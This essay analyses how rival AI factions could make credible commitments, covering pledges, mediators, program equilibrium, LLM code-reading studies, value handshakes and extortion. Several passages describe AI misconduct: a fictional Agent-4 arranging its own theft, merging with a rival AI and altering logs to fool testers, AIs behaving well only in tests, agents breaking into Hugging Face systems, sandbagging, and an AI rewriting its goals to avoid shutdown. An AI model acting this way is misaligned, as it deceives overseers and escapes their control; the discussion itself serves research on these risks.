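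Trading in small steps still leaves a problem in the last round. Each side has a reason to keep its tenth plot because it has no later swaps to lose. If both expect this, they have no reason to hand over the ninth, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The two sides could leave the number of stages open, or each could put up a deposit that it would lose by cheating. If cheating were always detected, a deposit worth slightly more than 1 would be enough for the last stage, and the prospect of further swaps would add to the deterrence in earlier stages. A single swap of all ten plots would need a deposit ten times as large.

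Trading in stages takes time and requires something divisible, so it would not help with a single dam. It can also give false reassurance, because a faction that intends to cheat on a large exchange has reason to be honest in small ones first. Its honesty in small exchanges is therefore weak evidence of how it will act in large ones. The stages should not grow much faster than the losses a faction would suffer by cheating.

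### Collateral

The economist Thomas Schelling described a kidnapper who wants to release a victim but fears that the victim will go to the police. The victim can confess to something shameful that the kidnapper could reveal, or do something shameful in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then safely release the victim, who would suffer by talking. *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) uses this case to introduce a general model of pledges, which economists also call hostages. A pledge makes a promise credible if the giver values the pledge more than the gain from cheating.

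Pledges can work even in a single exchange, where B has no later round to lose. If A notices a breach with probability *q*, B loses its pledge only with that probability, so the pledge must be worth at least the temptation divided by *q*. If the temptation is 1 and *q* = 0.25, the pledge must be worth at least 4 to B, twice what B gets from a round of cooperation.

Larger pledges are not always better, because B might lose its pledge without having cheated. Raub shows that this risk limits how much a side will put up. Suppose A's alarm goes off 25% of the time after a breach and 5% of the time when B is honest, and B forfeits the pledge whenever it goes off. Cheating adds 20 percentage points to B's risk of losing the pledge, so if B gains 1 by cheating, the pledge must be worth at least 5 to deter it. An honest B gains 1 by cooperating instead of arming and has a 5% chance of losing the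 pledge, so it will put up no more than 20. If the false alarm rate rose to 15%, the pledge would have to be worth at least 10 to deter cheating, but B would put up no more than about 6.7, so no pledge would work.

The holder may cheat too. If B's pledge were also worth 4 to A, A could gain more by keeping it than the 1 it would gain from the exchange. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) examined how hostages can support exchange. Parisi (2017) explains Williamson's "ugly princess" analogy, in which a besieged king with two daughters gives his enemy the less beautiful one as a hostage, so that the enemy is less tempted to run off with her. A good pledge is therefore worth a lot to its giver and little to its holder. After the swap described earlier, A could pledge the cloudy valley where its trees grow and B could pledge the desert that holds its solar panels, since neither could make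 much use of the other's pledge.

This arrangement works only if A is not spiteful. If A's spite is *s* = 0.5, A gains 2 units of utility by destroying a pledge worth 4 to B, even though the pledge is useless to A. Such a pledge also doesn't compensate A if B cheats, so A may want part of it in money.

After a breach, A would rather sell a pledge it has no use for back to B than destroy it. If B could buy it back for half its value, B would lose only half as much by cheating, and the pledge would have to be worth 8 instead of 4. The sides could prevent this by giving the pledge to a third party that would lose future business if it sold pledges back. They could also use a device that destroys the pledge automatically, but the damage from a false alarm would then be irreversible.

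The holder also has to know what the pledge is worth to its giver. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how John Marshal gave his son William to King Stephen of England as a hostage and then prepared for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he had another son and could make more. Stephen couldn't bring himself to do it. An AI that offers a copy of itself as a hostage may be in John's position, since it can make more copies. Land, energy and computing hardware make better pledges because they are harder to replace.

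### Mediators and enforced contracts

A mediator can remove the temptation by acting for both sides. Tewolde and colleagues consider a mediator whose plan everyone knows in advance. Each side may let the mediator decide for it. In the basin, the mediator could take control of weapons factories. If both sides hand over control, the mediator keeps both disarmed. If only one does, the mediator arms that side. If B hands over control, A gets 2 by doing the same but only 1 by staying out and arming. If B stays out and arms, A gets 1 either way. A therefore never does worse by using the mediator.

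This mediator doesn't need the power to punish anyone, but it must control every factory that could make weapons. If B kept a secret factory, it could arm while the mediator kept A disarmed. The mediator must also stick to its published plan, because a faction that bribed it or broke into its systems could otherwise use it to disarm a rival without fighting.

Under an enforced contract, the sides keep control of their own actions, but an enforcer changes the payoffs. Suppose a side that arms must pay the other 1.5. A side that arms alone then gets 1.5, less than the 2 it would get by keeping the promise. If the other side arms, staying disarmed and collecting the payment brings 1.5, while arming too brings 1 because the payments cancel out. Keeping the promise is therefore better whatever the other side does. If the enforcer detects only one breach in four, the payment must be more than 4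 for this to remain true.

Both sides must accept the contract before it takes effect. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's finding that separate, one-sided offers of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. The payment must also be valuable to the recipient, so B would want computing hardware instead of trees.

In theory, repeated dealing, reputation, mediators and contracts can all support mutual cooperation between selfish players, though repeated dealing and reputation work only if another round is likely enough. In experiments, AI agents have used some of these mechanisms much better than others.

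### No enforcer above the strongest factions

A contract between A and B needs an enforcer that can penalize either of them, and there may be nobody strong enough. A mediator that the factions could overpower has the same problem. Repeated dealing is less exposed to it, because each side punishes the other by withdrawing its own cooperation. Pledges can also work without a higher authority if each side holds something that the other wants back. In Raub's model, the parties give pledges voluntarily because their promises would otherwise be worthless.

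Weaker parties can sometimes restrain a stronger one by acting together. Medieval rulers wanted foreign merchants to visit, but a merchant had no court to turn to if a ruler seized his goods. One merchant staying away would hardly hurt the ruler, but a guild could organise a boycott by many. Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994), in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, argued that rulers encouraged merchant guilds because the guilds made the rulers' promises of safety credible. Trade grew when guilds formed, but it should have fallen if they were cartels seeking higher profits, as one rival explanation holds.

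A powerful faction might similarly let weaker ones organise so that they dare to trade with it. This works only if the strong faction gains more from continued trade than from seizing everything at once. The weaker factions must also be able to hold a boycott together, even if the strong one offers one of them a better deal to leave it. Organised partners can also cause problems, as some guilds did when they outlived their original purpose and exploited their position for profit.

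### When one side controls what the other sees

A and B each have their own sensors, but an AI dealing with the company that trained it may have no independent source of information. The company supplies its inputs, can erase its memory and can train it on false documents. The same problem could arise when human members of a faction make promises to their own AI systems, or when one faction runs its AI in another's data centres.

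Redwood Research proposes paying AI systems with hidden goals to reveal that they are misaligned, report security weaknesses or stop sabotaging safety research. The AI would have to trust the company to pay, and it could not sue because it isn't a legal person. The company could therefore donate money to a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, so the AI would mainly have to trust the foundation instead. The trustees would release some of the money once the company had confirmed part of the AI's cooperation. They would probably keep most of it in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

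An AI that doubts a promise will ask for more. If it gives up something worth 1 to help and sees only a one in four chance that the company will deliver, the company must offer at least 4. The extra amount can use up all the gains from the deal, and a very generous offer may be less believable.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding long-term promises where possible. People could buy things they can check immediately, such as evidence that an AI has deliberately done badly on tests. They could pay with something that the AI can verify and the company can't take back. Money in a bank account is a poor choice unless the AI can spend it at once, because the AI can't legally own it. An AI's promise not to seize power is harder to buy, because people can usually tell only afterward whether the AI kept it.

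The AI may also doubt that the offer is real. Developers often test AI systems in invented situations, so an offer of payment for admitting misalignment could be a trap. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* suggests that companies stop using fake deals in their tests. They could also adopt a publicly known phrase, include it only in truthful messages, and block outside users from sending it. They could promise to compensate an AI that ends up worse off for helping them. But the AI may learn about these policies only from data that the company controls.

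A capable AI might still find a reason to trust an offer it cannot inspect. If it does AI research for the company, it needs mostly accurate knowledge of the field, which it can use to judge how hard the evidence for an offer would be to fake. If faking the evidence would cost the company more than paying the AI, the AI has a reason to believe the offer. This argument fails if companies can cheaply give AI systems false beliefs, and training on fabricated documents already does this reasonably well. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* therefore suggests halting some research on deceiving AI systems.

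A faction that runs its AI on a rival's machines has a more direct remedy if it also controls its own site. Before doing its part of a deal, it can ask the rival to deliver computing hardware to that site, and it can check the delivery with its own sensors.

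## Secure promises by inspecting the other side's AI

If A and B could read each other's AI systems, they could keep weapons out of the basin even in a one-time deal with no collateral or outside enforcer. Each would hand its decision to a program that disarms only if the other's program does too. Neither could then gain by arming, because the other would arm as well.

Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied this arrangement in *Program Equilibrium*. Each side submits a program that takes the other program's code as input and then chooses an action. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither side could do better by submitting a different one. The payoffs are again 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

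### Three programs that cooperate

*Cooperate only with a copy.* This program cooperates if the other side's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both sides submit it, each gets 2. If B submits anything else, A's program defects and B gets at most 1, so B has no reason to switch.

This method is fragile because the two texts must match exactly. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment, which doesn't change how the program runs, is enough to make the other side defect. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a world of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques.

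*Cooperate if there is a proof that the other side will.* Barasz and colleagues analysed a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Nobody can exploit this program as long as its logic proves only true statements.

Two such programs might seem stuck, each waiting for a proof about the other. A 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows that they aren't. If a logical system can prove that "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument then runs as follows:

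1. Take the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. If it had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates. Both would then cooperate, and the statement would be true.
3. The logical system can establish step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

The two programs can be written in different programming languages. The original version searched through proofs of any length, which no real computer can do, but Andrew Critch later proved that the method still works with a high enough limit on proof length.

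Small changes to the rule can reverse the result. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, examined a more trusting program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other side will defect. Two of these programs defect against each other, because Löb's theorem works for defection just as it did for cooperation. If proofs are limited to ten characters, the trusting program cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that in their logical system the cautious program always exploits the trusting one. A designer therefore can't reliably predict what a program will do from a plain description of it.

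A program could run the other side's program and copy its action. If both sides did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, without end. Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution is to cooperate immediately with a small probability ε and simulate otherwise. With ε = 0.1, the chain of simulations stops after ten programs on average. The last program cooperates and each program above it copies that action, so both sides cooperate.

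The chance of immediate cooperation, ε, must not be too high. A side that always defects gets 3 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε. This is more than the 2 from mutual cooperation if ε is above 1/2. With the slightly different payoffs in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), the limit is 2/3. Simulation avoids the search for proofs, but each side has to run the other's whole AI, possibly many times. It also fails if the AI can tell a simulation from the real decision, for instance by checking a clock.

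Oesterheld showed that the proof-based and simulation-based programs also cooperate with each other, while the program that cooperates only with copies of itself does not cooperate with any of them. A and B could therefore each use either method without agreeing on one beforehand. But bargaining, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, offers several ways to cooperate, so programs that follow different fairness rules could fail to reach a deal even if each fully understood the other's code. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a side gains nothing by submitting a cooperative program against one that always defects.

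### Can language models read each other's programs?

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), formal proofs about an opponent's large program are infeasible in practice. In a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's code, the top three ignored it and played at random. Language models might do better because they can judge what a program is likely to do without proving it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters.

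In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 87.6% of the time, and still scored 84.2% after the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. The models did worse on programs that acted partly at random.

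Whether 88% accuracy is enough depends on how much a successful cheat would gain. Suppose A judges B's program correctly 88% of the time, whether B is honest or not, and keeps its promise only if the program looks honest. An honest B gets 2 when A judges it correctly and 0 otherwise, an average of 1.76. A cheating B gets 3 when A is fooled and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.24, so B does better by being honest. If arming against a disarmed A were worth 11 instead of 3, cheating would average 2.2, and A's inspection would no longer deter B. Accuracy could also be much lower in practice, because the 239 programs came from a public library and nobody had written them to fool a language model.

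Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each of ten matches, the agents could read the code their opponent had used in the previous match and rewrite their own. Some had instructions to maximise their payoff honestly, some to use deception where it helped, and some simply to maximise their payoff. The programs examined their opponent's code much less after the first match, as the agents came to rely on what they had learned between matches.

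Open code allowed cooperation but did not ensure it. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. However, in a simulation where the more successful types became more common, a population of either honest or deceptive agents was stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a coin-collecting game, agents that simply maximised their payoff displaced both types.

Glass replaced code with strategies written in ordinary English. One player could split a sum equally or keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both players' strategies and worked out which choice the first player's strategy required. Of nine strategies, the most successful shared only with players who would share with it. Always sharing came eighth, and always keeping the whole sum came last. The setup favoured cooperation, because with a sum of 60, a player gained as much from receiving one equal split as it lost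 by granting about five. The language model also applied every strategy as written, so no player could publish one strategy and follow another.

### Cooperation based on similarity

Factions that cannot read each other's code may still know that their AI systems are alike. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability *b* and will otherwise defect. Cooperating then brings A an average of 2*b*, while defecting always brings 1, so A does better by cooperating if *b* is above one half. This reasoning is controversial. Many decision theorists hold that A should defect whatever the correlation, because A's choice does not cause B's.

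In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Without this information, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. Each rate comes from only ten trials.

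In their written reasoning, the models mostly considered their own payoff rather than the total, so the result is relevant to selfish factions. But the models were easy to mislead. They cooperated about as often whatever the similarity score measured, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. A faction could exploit this by forging a high score. Even a true score might measure only how the two systems answer test questions, and two AIs that reason in the same style can still have instructions to pursue opposed goals.

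### Building a joint successor

A and B could also replace their separate AIs with one that carries out their treaty, as Alexander's paperclip and thumbtack makers do. People who write about AI often call this a *value handshake*. The two sides would have to agree on the new AI's goal, build it where both can watch, and give it their weapons and data centres. During the handover, either side could hide a copy of its old AI or a reserve of chips.

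The sides need to choose the successor's goal carefully, because maximising a weighted sum of their goals can leave one side with nothing. Suppose the successor maximises 0.6 times the number of paperclips plus 0.4 times the number of thumbtacks, and a tonne of steel makes equal numbers of either. It would make only paperclips, because every tonne adds more to the total that way. If the sides want 60% of the steel to go to paperclips, the treaty has to specify that share or use a formula such as Nash's product, which gives neither side everything.

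The founders of a merged AI may also hold different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) considers deals that neither founder could improve for itself without making the other worse off, with each judging by its own beliefs at the time of signing. The paper proves that under such a deal, the AI can't keep fixed weights on the founders' goals. The AI must multiply each founder's weight by the probability that founder had assigned to what the AI later observes, so influence shifts towards the founder whose predictions come true.

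Suppose A is 90% sure that the next decade will be wet and B is 90% sure that it will be dry. They start with equal weights, and each side's utility is its share of the basin. If the decade is wet, the weights become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the successor gives A the whole basin. If it is dry, B gets everything. This arrangement is in effect a bet, and both sides sign because each expects 0.9 of the basin from it, compared with 0.5 from an equal split.

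One of the founders will regret the bet, and by then it must be unable to leave the merger. The bet also gives both sides a reason to tamper with the successor's rain gauges. If the founders shared their evidence before the merger and reached the same forecast, the weights would stay fixed and the risk would disappear. Founders who still disagree could insist on fixed weights, but each would give up something it expects to win.

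The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a looser kind of merger in a fictional scenario. An American AI called Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, and the copy meets Deep-1, the AI that effectively runs a Chinese company. To stop either from defecting, they form a combined entity from hundreds of thousands of copies of both and spread it through all the company's work. They stay together because each depends on the other. The company's managers later freeze the copies of Agent-4, so in the story people who control the hardware can still break up a merger between AIs. The scenario illustrates how such a deal might look but isn't evidence that AIs would make one.

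### Would superintelligence make contracts unbreakable?

Optimists such as Dai expect advanced AIs to make binding commitments far more reliably than people can. A superintelligent AI might find proofs that today's researchers can't, or design a successor simple enough for both sides to understand. But it could also be better at hiding things, and the contract would still depend on whether the program being inspected is the one in control.

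Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes, the only stable outcomes in which each side settles on one program are those of the ordinary game without inspection. In the basin, B could show A a peaceful program and run a different one. A's program would respond to the peaceful one by disarming, so B would gain by arming. A could do the same, so both would arm.

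Testing an AI's behaviour has the same weakness. If B's AI can tell A's tests from real situations, it can behave well in every test and still attack. In the AI Futures scenario, the US government has Agent-4 and a rival AI called Elara-3 test each other for a week, with access to each other's memories and logs. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is hostile. But Agent-4 has already altered its logs and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists can't tell which to believe.

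Access to the real network would not be enough either, because by late 2026 no method could reliably establish a frontier AI's goals from the very large set of numbers that make up its network. Developers have trouble even with their own systems. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Duclaux and colleagues note that some of the agents had ended their own runs to get information for others. A rival faction would usually have less access than the developer, and the AI's owner might want to mislead it.

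A faction may also fall behind while it makes its AI easier to inspect, as Clifton warned. With the odds and losses of the earlier example, war today is worth 0.5 to A, and a treaty would give it 0.6. If A spends two months on a transparent successor while B builds drones, and A's chance of winning falls by five percentage points a month, the treaty will give A only 0.5, the same as war today. In the AI Futures scenario, the company Elaris Labs at first keeps its AI's reasoning in readable text, but it falls behind its rivals and switches to a faster form of reasoning that people cannot read.

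Despite these obstacles, the two sides might be able to make binding promises if both could tie their AIs to the hardware that runs them and had time to study a simple design. The same technology would let a faction bind itself to carry out threats.

### Checking machines and checking motives

A can check some facts about B without understanding B's AI. Large data centres need a lot of electricity, cooling and specialised chips, and A's inspectors could measure the power supply and count the chips. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check how an owner uses the chips. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the neural network it was training, and the owner would keep records that let inspectors confirm how the training had produced that snapshot. Inspectors would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large hidden stock.

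Cryptographic methods could support narrower claims about a single decision. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (Xie, 2026) distinguishes proof of what an AI was authorized to do from proof that a particular rule was applied to particular inputs. Neither proof shows that the inputs were true or that the AI serves its owner's unstated aims.

Xie's theoretical model shows why verification can leave a dispute unresolved. Suppose B is selling A a pumping station, and both sides' AIs follow the rule that the price should be half of the station's value to A. B's AI estimates that value at 100 and asks for 50. A's AI estimates it at 80 and will pay no more than 40. B can prove that it followed the rule, but they still have no deal, because they disagree about the station's value and the proof doesn't cover that.

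| B's claim | What A could check | What might still be hidden |
|---|---|---|
| This site has at most 10,000 chips | Inspections, power use, chip sales | Another site |
| The chips trained only the declared AI | Snapshots and training records | Training on unregistered chips |
| The agreed program made this decision | Proof that the program ran | A second program that controls the drones |
| B's AI does not want to attack | Past conduct, tests, study of the network | How it would act in situations that the tests left out |

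The first three claims concern events that leave physical or digital traces. The last one concerns what B's AI would do in the future, including after a change in the balance of power. A treaty is therefore easier to check if it limits what B can do. A ban on bases near A's control centres, for instance, protects A even if B's AI is hostile. But the two sides would have to revise limits on chips if better software let the same number of chips do more.

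### Committing to stated values

Factions could commit to openly stated values instead of revealing their utility functions. Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) propose this in *Full-Stack Alignment*, a paper mainly about how AI systems and institutions should represent what people care about. They argue that a utility function records what an agent prefers but not why. A statement of values can include the reasons, such as valuing honesty because it makes trust possible, and those reasons can guide decisions in unforeseen situations.

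This could suit A and B for two reasons. From B's full utility function, A could learn exactly how little B would accept and use that against B in bargaining. A commitment by B to keep the river fit for everyone downstream would reveal much less. It would also cover cases that a detailed treaty had missed, such as a new coolant that isn't on the treaty's list of banned pollutants.

But a faction planning to poison the river would profess the same value. Edelman and colleagues want values to have more structure than a slogan or a paragraph of text, which would make it harder for B to reinterpret its promise later. That structure would not show that B was sincere, and good conduct while the stakes are low would be only weak evidence of sincerity. A can rely on B's stated value more safely if the treaty names actions that would violate it, A can detect those actions, and B would forfeit a pledge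 if it took them.

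## Keep trade from turning into extortion

A side that can bind itself to keep a promise can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Suppose A owns a forest outside the basin and a pumping station that B wants. On a scale where the whole basin is worth 1 to each side, the forest is worth 0.2 to A and nothing to B, and the station is worth 0.1 to each. B commits to burning down the forest, using drones and fuel worth 0.01, unless A hands over the station.

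### Offers and threats

The difference between a threat and an offer depends on how A's position compares with what it would have been without B. Without B, A would have both the forest and the station. Now A will lose one of them whatever it does. If B had instead offered to clear firebreaks around the forest in return for the station, A could have refused and been no worse off than without B. Forethought makes a similar distinction. Both parties to a trade can agree that it made the world no worse, but the victim of a threat may think the threat made the world worse even if nobody carries it out.

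This comparison can mislead when two sides want the same land. If B plans a data centre where A wants trees, A is worse off than it would be without B, but B isn't threatening anyone. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a threatened action as one that the threatener would otherwise have no interest in taking. B would build the data centre even if A had nothing to offer, but it would burn the forest only to influence A. However, A may not know B's motives. B could draw up plans for a data centre it doesn't want and ask A to pay it to cancel them.

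Hard bargaining can also look like extortion. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. Refusing to settle for less than $80 seems close to blackmail, while asking for $50 seems reasonable. A barista who won't hand over a coffee until the customer pays $3.95 is also withholding something, but nobody would call that blackmail. Forethought notes that legal systems ban blackmail and threats of violence but still allow some threats that destroy value, which suggests that an objective line is hard to draw.

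### Why value conflict makes threats cheap

B gains 0.1 if A gives in and loses 0.01 if A refuses and B burns the forest. Making the threat benefits B on average if A's chance of giving in is above 0.01/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 9%. If B valued the forest half as much as A does, B would lose another 0.1 by burning it, and the threat would benefit B on average only if A's chance of giving in were above 52%.

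B has no such reason for restraint because it places no value on the forest. The same difference in values creates opportunities for trade, since B might also be able to protect the forest while giving up little. But Forethought argues that, with the same resources, a threatener usually gets more leverage by threatening to cause harm than by threatening to withhold or destroy something good. In its example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob hands over resources, which she will use for things he doesn't value.

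### When better commitments do more damage

Once A has refused, B loses 0.01 by burning the forest and gains nothing, so A has reason to doubt the threat unless B can commit in advance to carrying it out.

Partial progress in making commitments credible could increase the total losses from conflict, as Clifton warned. Suppose, for example, that B doesn't know whether the forest is worth 0.4 or 0.2 to A, with equal probability. Both sides know the chance that B would carry out its threat if A refused. A gives in if this chance, multiplied by the forest's value to A, is more than the 0.1 it would lose by handing over the station.

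| Chance that B carries out a refused threat | A values the forest at 0.4 | A values the forest at 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Refuses | Refuses | B makes no threat |
| 40% | Gives in | Refuses | The forest burns 20% of the time |
| 60% | Gives in | Gives in | B always gets the station |

Raising B's credibility from 20% to 40% causes fires. Raising it to 60% ends them, but only because A always surrenders. The example assumes that B can't adjust its demand. Clifton supports the general claim with internal modelling at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which is better evidence that this can happen than that it usually would.

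### How rare threats could cancel the gains from trade

Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, who wrote *Convergence and Compromise* for Forethought, argue that even a few executed threats could destroy most of the value of a future in which different groups trade. Let the best use of all resources be worth 1. If factions spend a fraction *t* of all resources on carrying out threats, and each unit spent this way does *w* times as much harm as a unit spent well does good, the total value is

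(1 − *t*) − *tw*

If *t* is 2% and *w* is 50, the total is 0.98 − 1.00 = −0.02, which is slightly worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill's example uses 1% and a weight of 100, which gives −0.01.

Threats can cancel the gains from trade well before they reduce a side's utility to zero. In the earlier swap of nearby for distant resources, trade raised each side's utility from 0.5 to 0.9. If executed threats have a weight of 50, spending only about 0.8% of resources on them would bring that utility back to 0.5.

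The result depends mainly on how much weight harms get relative to benefits. If they counted equally, spending 2% of resources on threats would leave a total of 0.96. Some moral views give suffering much more weight than happiness. A high weight could also arise without such a view if the same resources can destroy more value than they can create. In the forest example, B spends 0.01 to destroy something worth 0.2 to A, a ratio of 20. With a weight of 20, spending 2% on threats gives a total of 0.58.

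The calculation also assumes that threateners cause as much harm as they can with each unit of resources, and that everyone else uses theirs in the best possible way. It counts only threats that someone carries out, so it leaves out what A loses by giving in. The forest survives, but B gains resources that it may use for things A considers worthless. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the best values may be the least willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

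How much damage executed threats do also depends on how a moral view combines good and bad. If a view caps the total value of the future and lets good things offset bad ones without giving the bad extra weight, a few executed threats do little damage. If it caps the good but not the bad and counts them separately, no amount of good can make up for enough harm.

The 2% and the weight of 50 are not estimates. There is little public research on how often such threats would occur, partly because researchers worry that writing about them could make them more likely. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill treats trade as a good reason for optimism about the future, but he sets aside the risk of suffering on a vast scale and calls this "a big caveat".

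### Refusing to give in

One defence is never to give in to threats. If B is certain that A will refuse, B can only lose 0.01 by threatening the forest, so B has no reason to do it. Yudkowsky's rule for unfair offers leads to the same policy, because if B deserves nothing for making a threat, A's probability of accepting is zero.

The policy prevents threats only if B believes that A will follow it. B must be more than about 91% sure that A will refuse, or more than 99% sure if B would lose only 0.001 by burning the forest. The less B would lose by carrying out a threat, the more convincing A's policy has to be. If B is spiteful enough to gain more from A's loss than it loses by burning the forest, even certainty that A will refuse won't deter it.

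A can build a record of refusing threats, but refusing small ones is only weak evidence that it would let something precious burn. B might also commit to its threat before it learns of A's policy, or commit to ignoring the policy. Both would then keep their commitments and the forest would burn, much as incompatible demands can lead to war.

A also needs a rule for deciding what counts as a threat. Miller and colleagues point out that an AI with a broad aversion to blackmail might become unwilling to pay some of its enemies to change sides, even when that could be a good deal. But if A's rule is too narrow, B could disguise a threat as an ordinary plan that A can pay B to drop.

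Some threats exploit an agent that weighs every possible outcome by its probability. In *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands a small payment from an AI that wants paperclips and threatens to wipe out paperclips across the universe. The AI might pay even if it puts the chance that the stranger could do this at one in a trillion, because the possible loss is so large. A policy of refusing such demands would protect the AI, but it would then have to act against its own calculation.

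### Changing one's own goals

An AI might make its refusals believable by changing what it wants. Miller and colleagues argue that an AI would have reason to do this if it expected the change to serve its present goals, it cared how others treated it, and others could see at least part of its goals. For example, A's AI could make itself so averse to giving in to blackmail that it would rather lose the forest.

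The same method could make an AI a more dangerous opponent. It could give itself a desire for revenge, or such a strong aversion to getting less than $80 out of $100 that the other side gives way. Two AIs that both made the second change would get nothing when they met. An AI could also change its goals to make a promise believable. In the paper's opening story, an AI that wants paperclips expects its programmers to turn it off. They wouldn't believe a promise to respect their wishes, so it rewrites its goals to give those wishes half the weight, because it expects to make more paperclips that way.

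Miller and colleagues present this as a challenge to the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If intelligent AIs under competitive pressure adopt goals that help them bargain, their goals will depend partly on their intelligence and surroundings. Miller and colleagues expect that in extreme competition without coordination, the surviving AIs will give up nearly all of their original goals. They accept that the thesis would hold for an AI far more powerful than everyone else. Their examples are also consistent with the weaker claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence in some environment.

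Changing goals is risky for the AI too. Suppose an AI that wants paperclips and one that wants thumbtacks each agree to value both equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. Under their new goals, the extra thumbtacks from joining it could make up for losing every paperclip, so both agree. After two voluntary changes, the first AI hates the paperclips it originally wanted. It could have protected itself by making its first change on the condition that any later change also served its original goal.

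One objection to the argument is that an AI would do even better by only pretending to change its goals. Miller and colleagues acknowledge this problem. An AI could hide a program that later restores its old goals, and others would distrust it because they know this is possible. The argument therefore depends on whether others can reliably inspect an AI's goals, and no method made this possible for frontier AIs by late 2026.

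If inspection did become reliable, an AI could bargain through a representative with different goals. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* studies representatives of this kind. Bargaining pressure would then give the AI less reason to change its own final goals. But its opponents might be no safer, since a representative that wants revenge could do just as much damage as an AI that wants revenge itself.

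### Surrogate goals

A refusal policy makes B's threats useless, whereas a *surrogate goal* leaves B with the same bargaining power but directs its threats at something harmless. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Alice, who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a local market. Bob can instruct his AI agent to care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about preventing the adverts. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in. If the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

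A could use the same method by making its AI care as much about B burning 0.01 worth of B's own fuel in an empty field as about B burning the forest. The table shows the average results if A's AI gives in to half of all threats and B carries out the rest.

| B's threat | A's average loss | B's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Burn the forest | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Burn its own fuel | 0.05 | 0.045 |

A's loss falls by two thirds, and B does just as well. A doesn't need to work out how strong B's bargaining position is, as it would if it offered B a fixed payment to leave it alone.

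B also has no reason to switch to the harmless threat, because both threats bring it the same gain. A could give B a reason by making its AI slightly less likely to give in when B threatens the forest. But if B ignored the surrogate goal or failed to notice it, the forest would burn more often than before. A spiteful B would still prefer to threaten the forest, because it would get some satisfaction from the fire if A refused. The surrogate goal could also lead B to make additional threats that it would otherwise be afraid to make, because other factions might punish B for burning a forest but not for burning its own fuel.

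B must also be able to verify that A's AI really cares about the fuel. A would prefer an AI that appears to care but always refuses B's demands, since A loses nothing when the fuel burns. B therefore has to find out how the AI would respond in a real confrontation.

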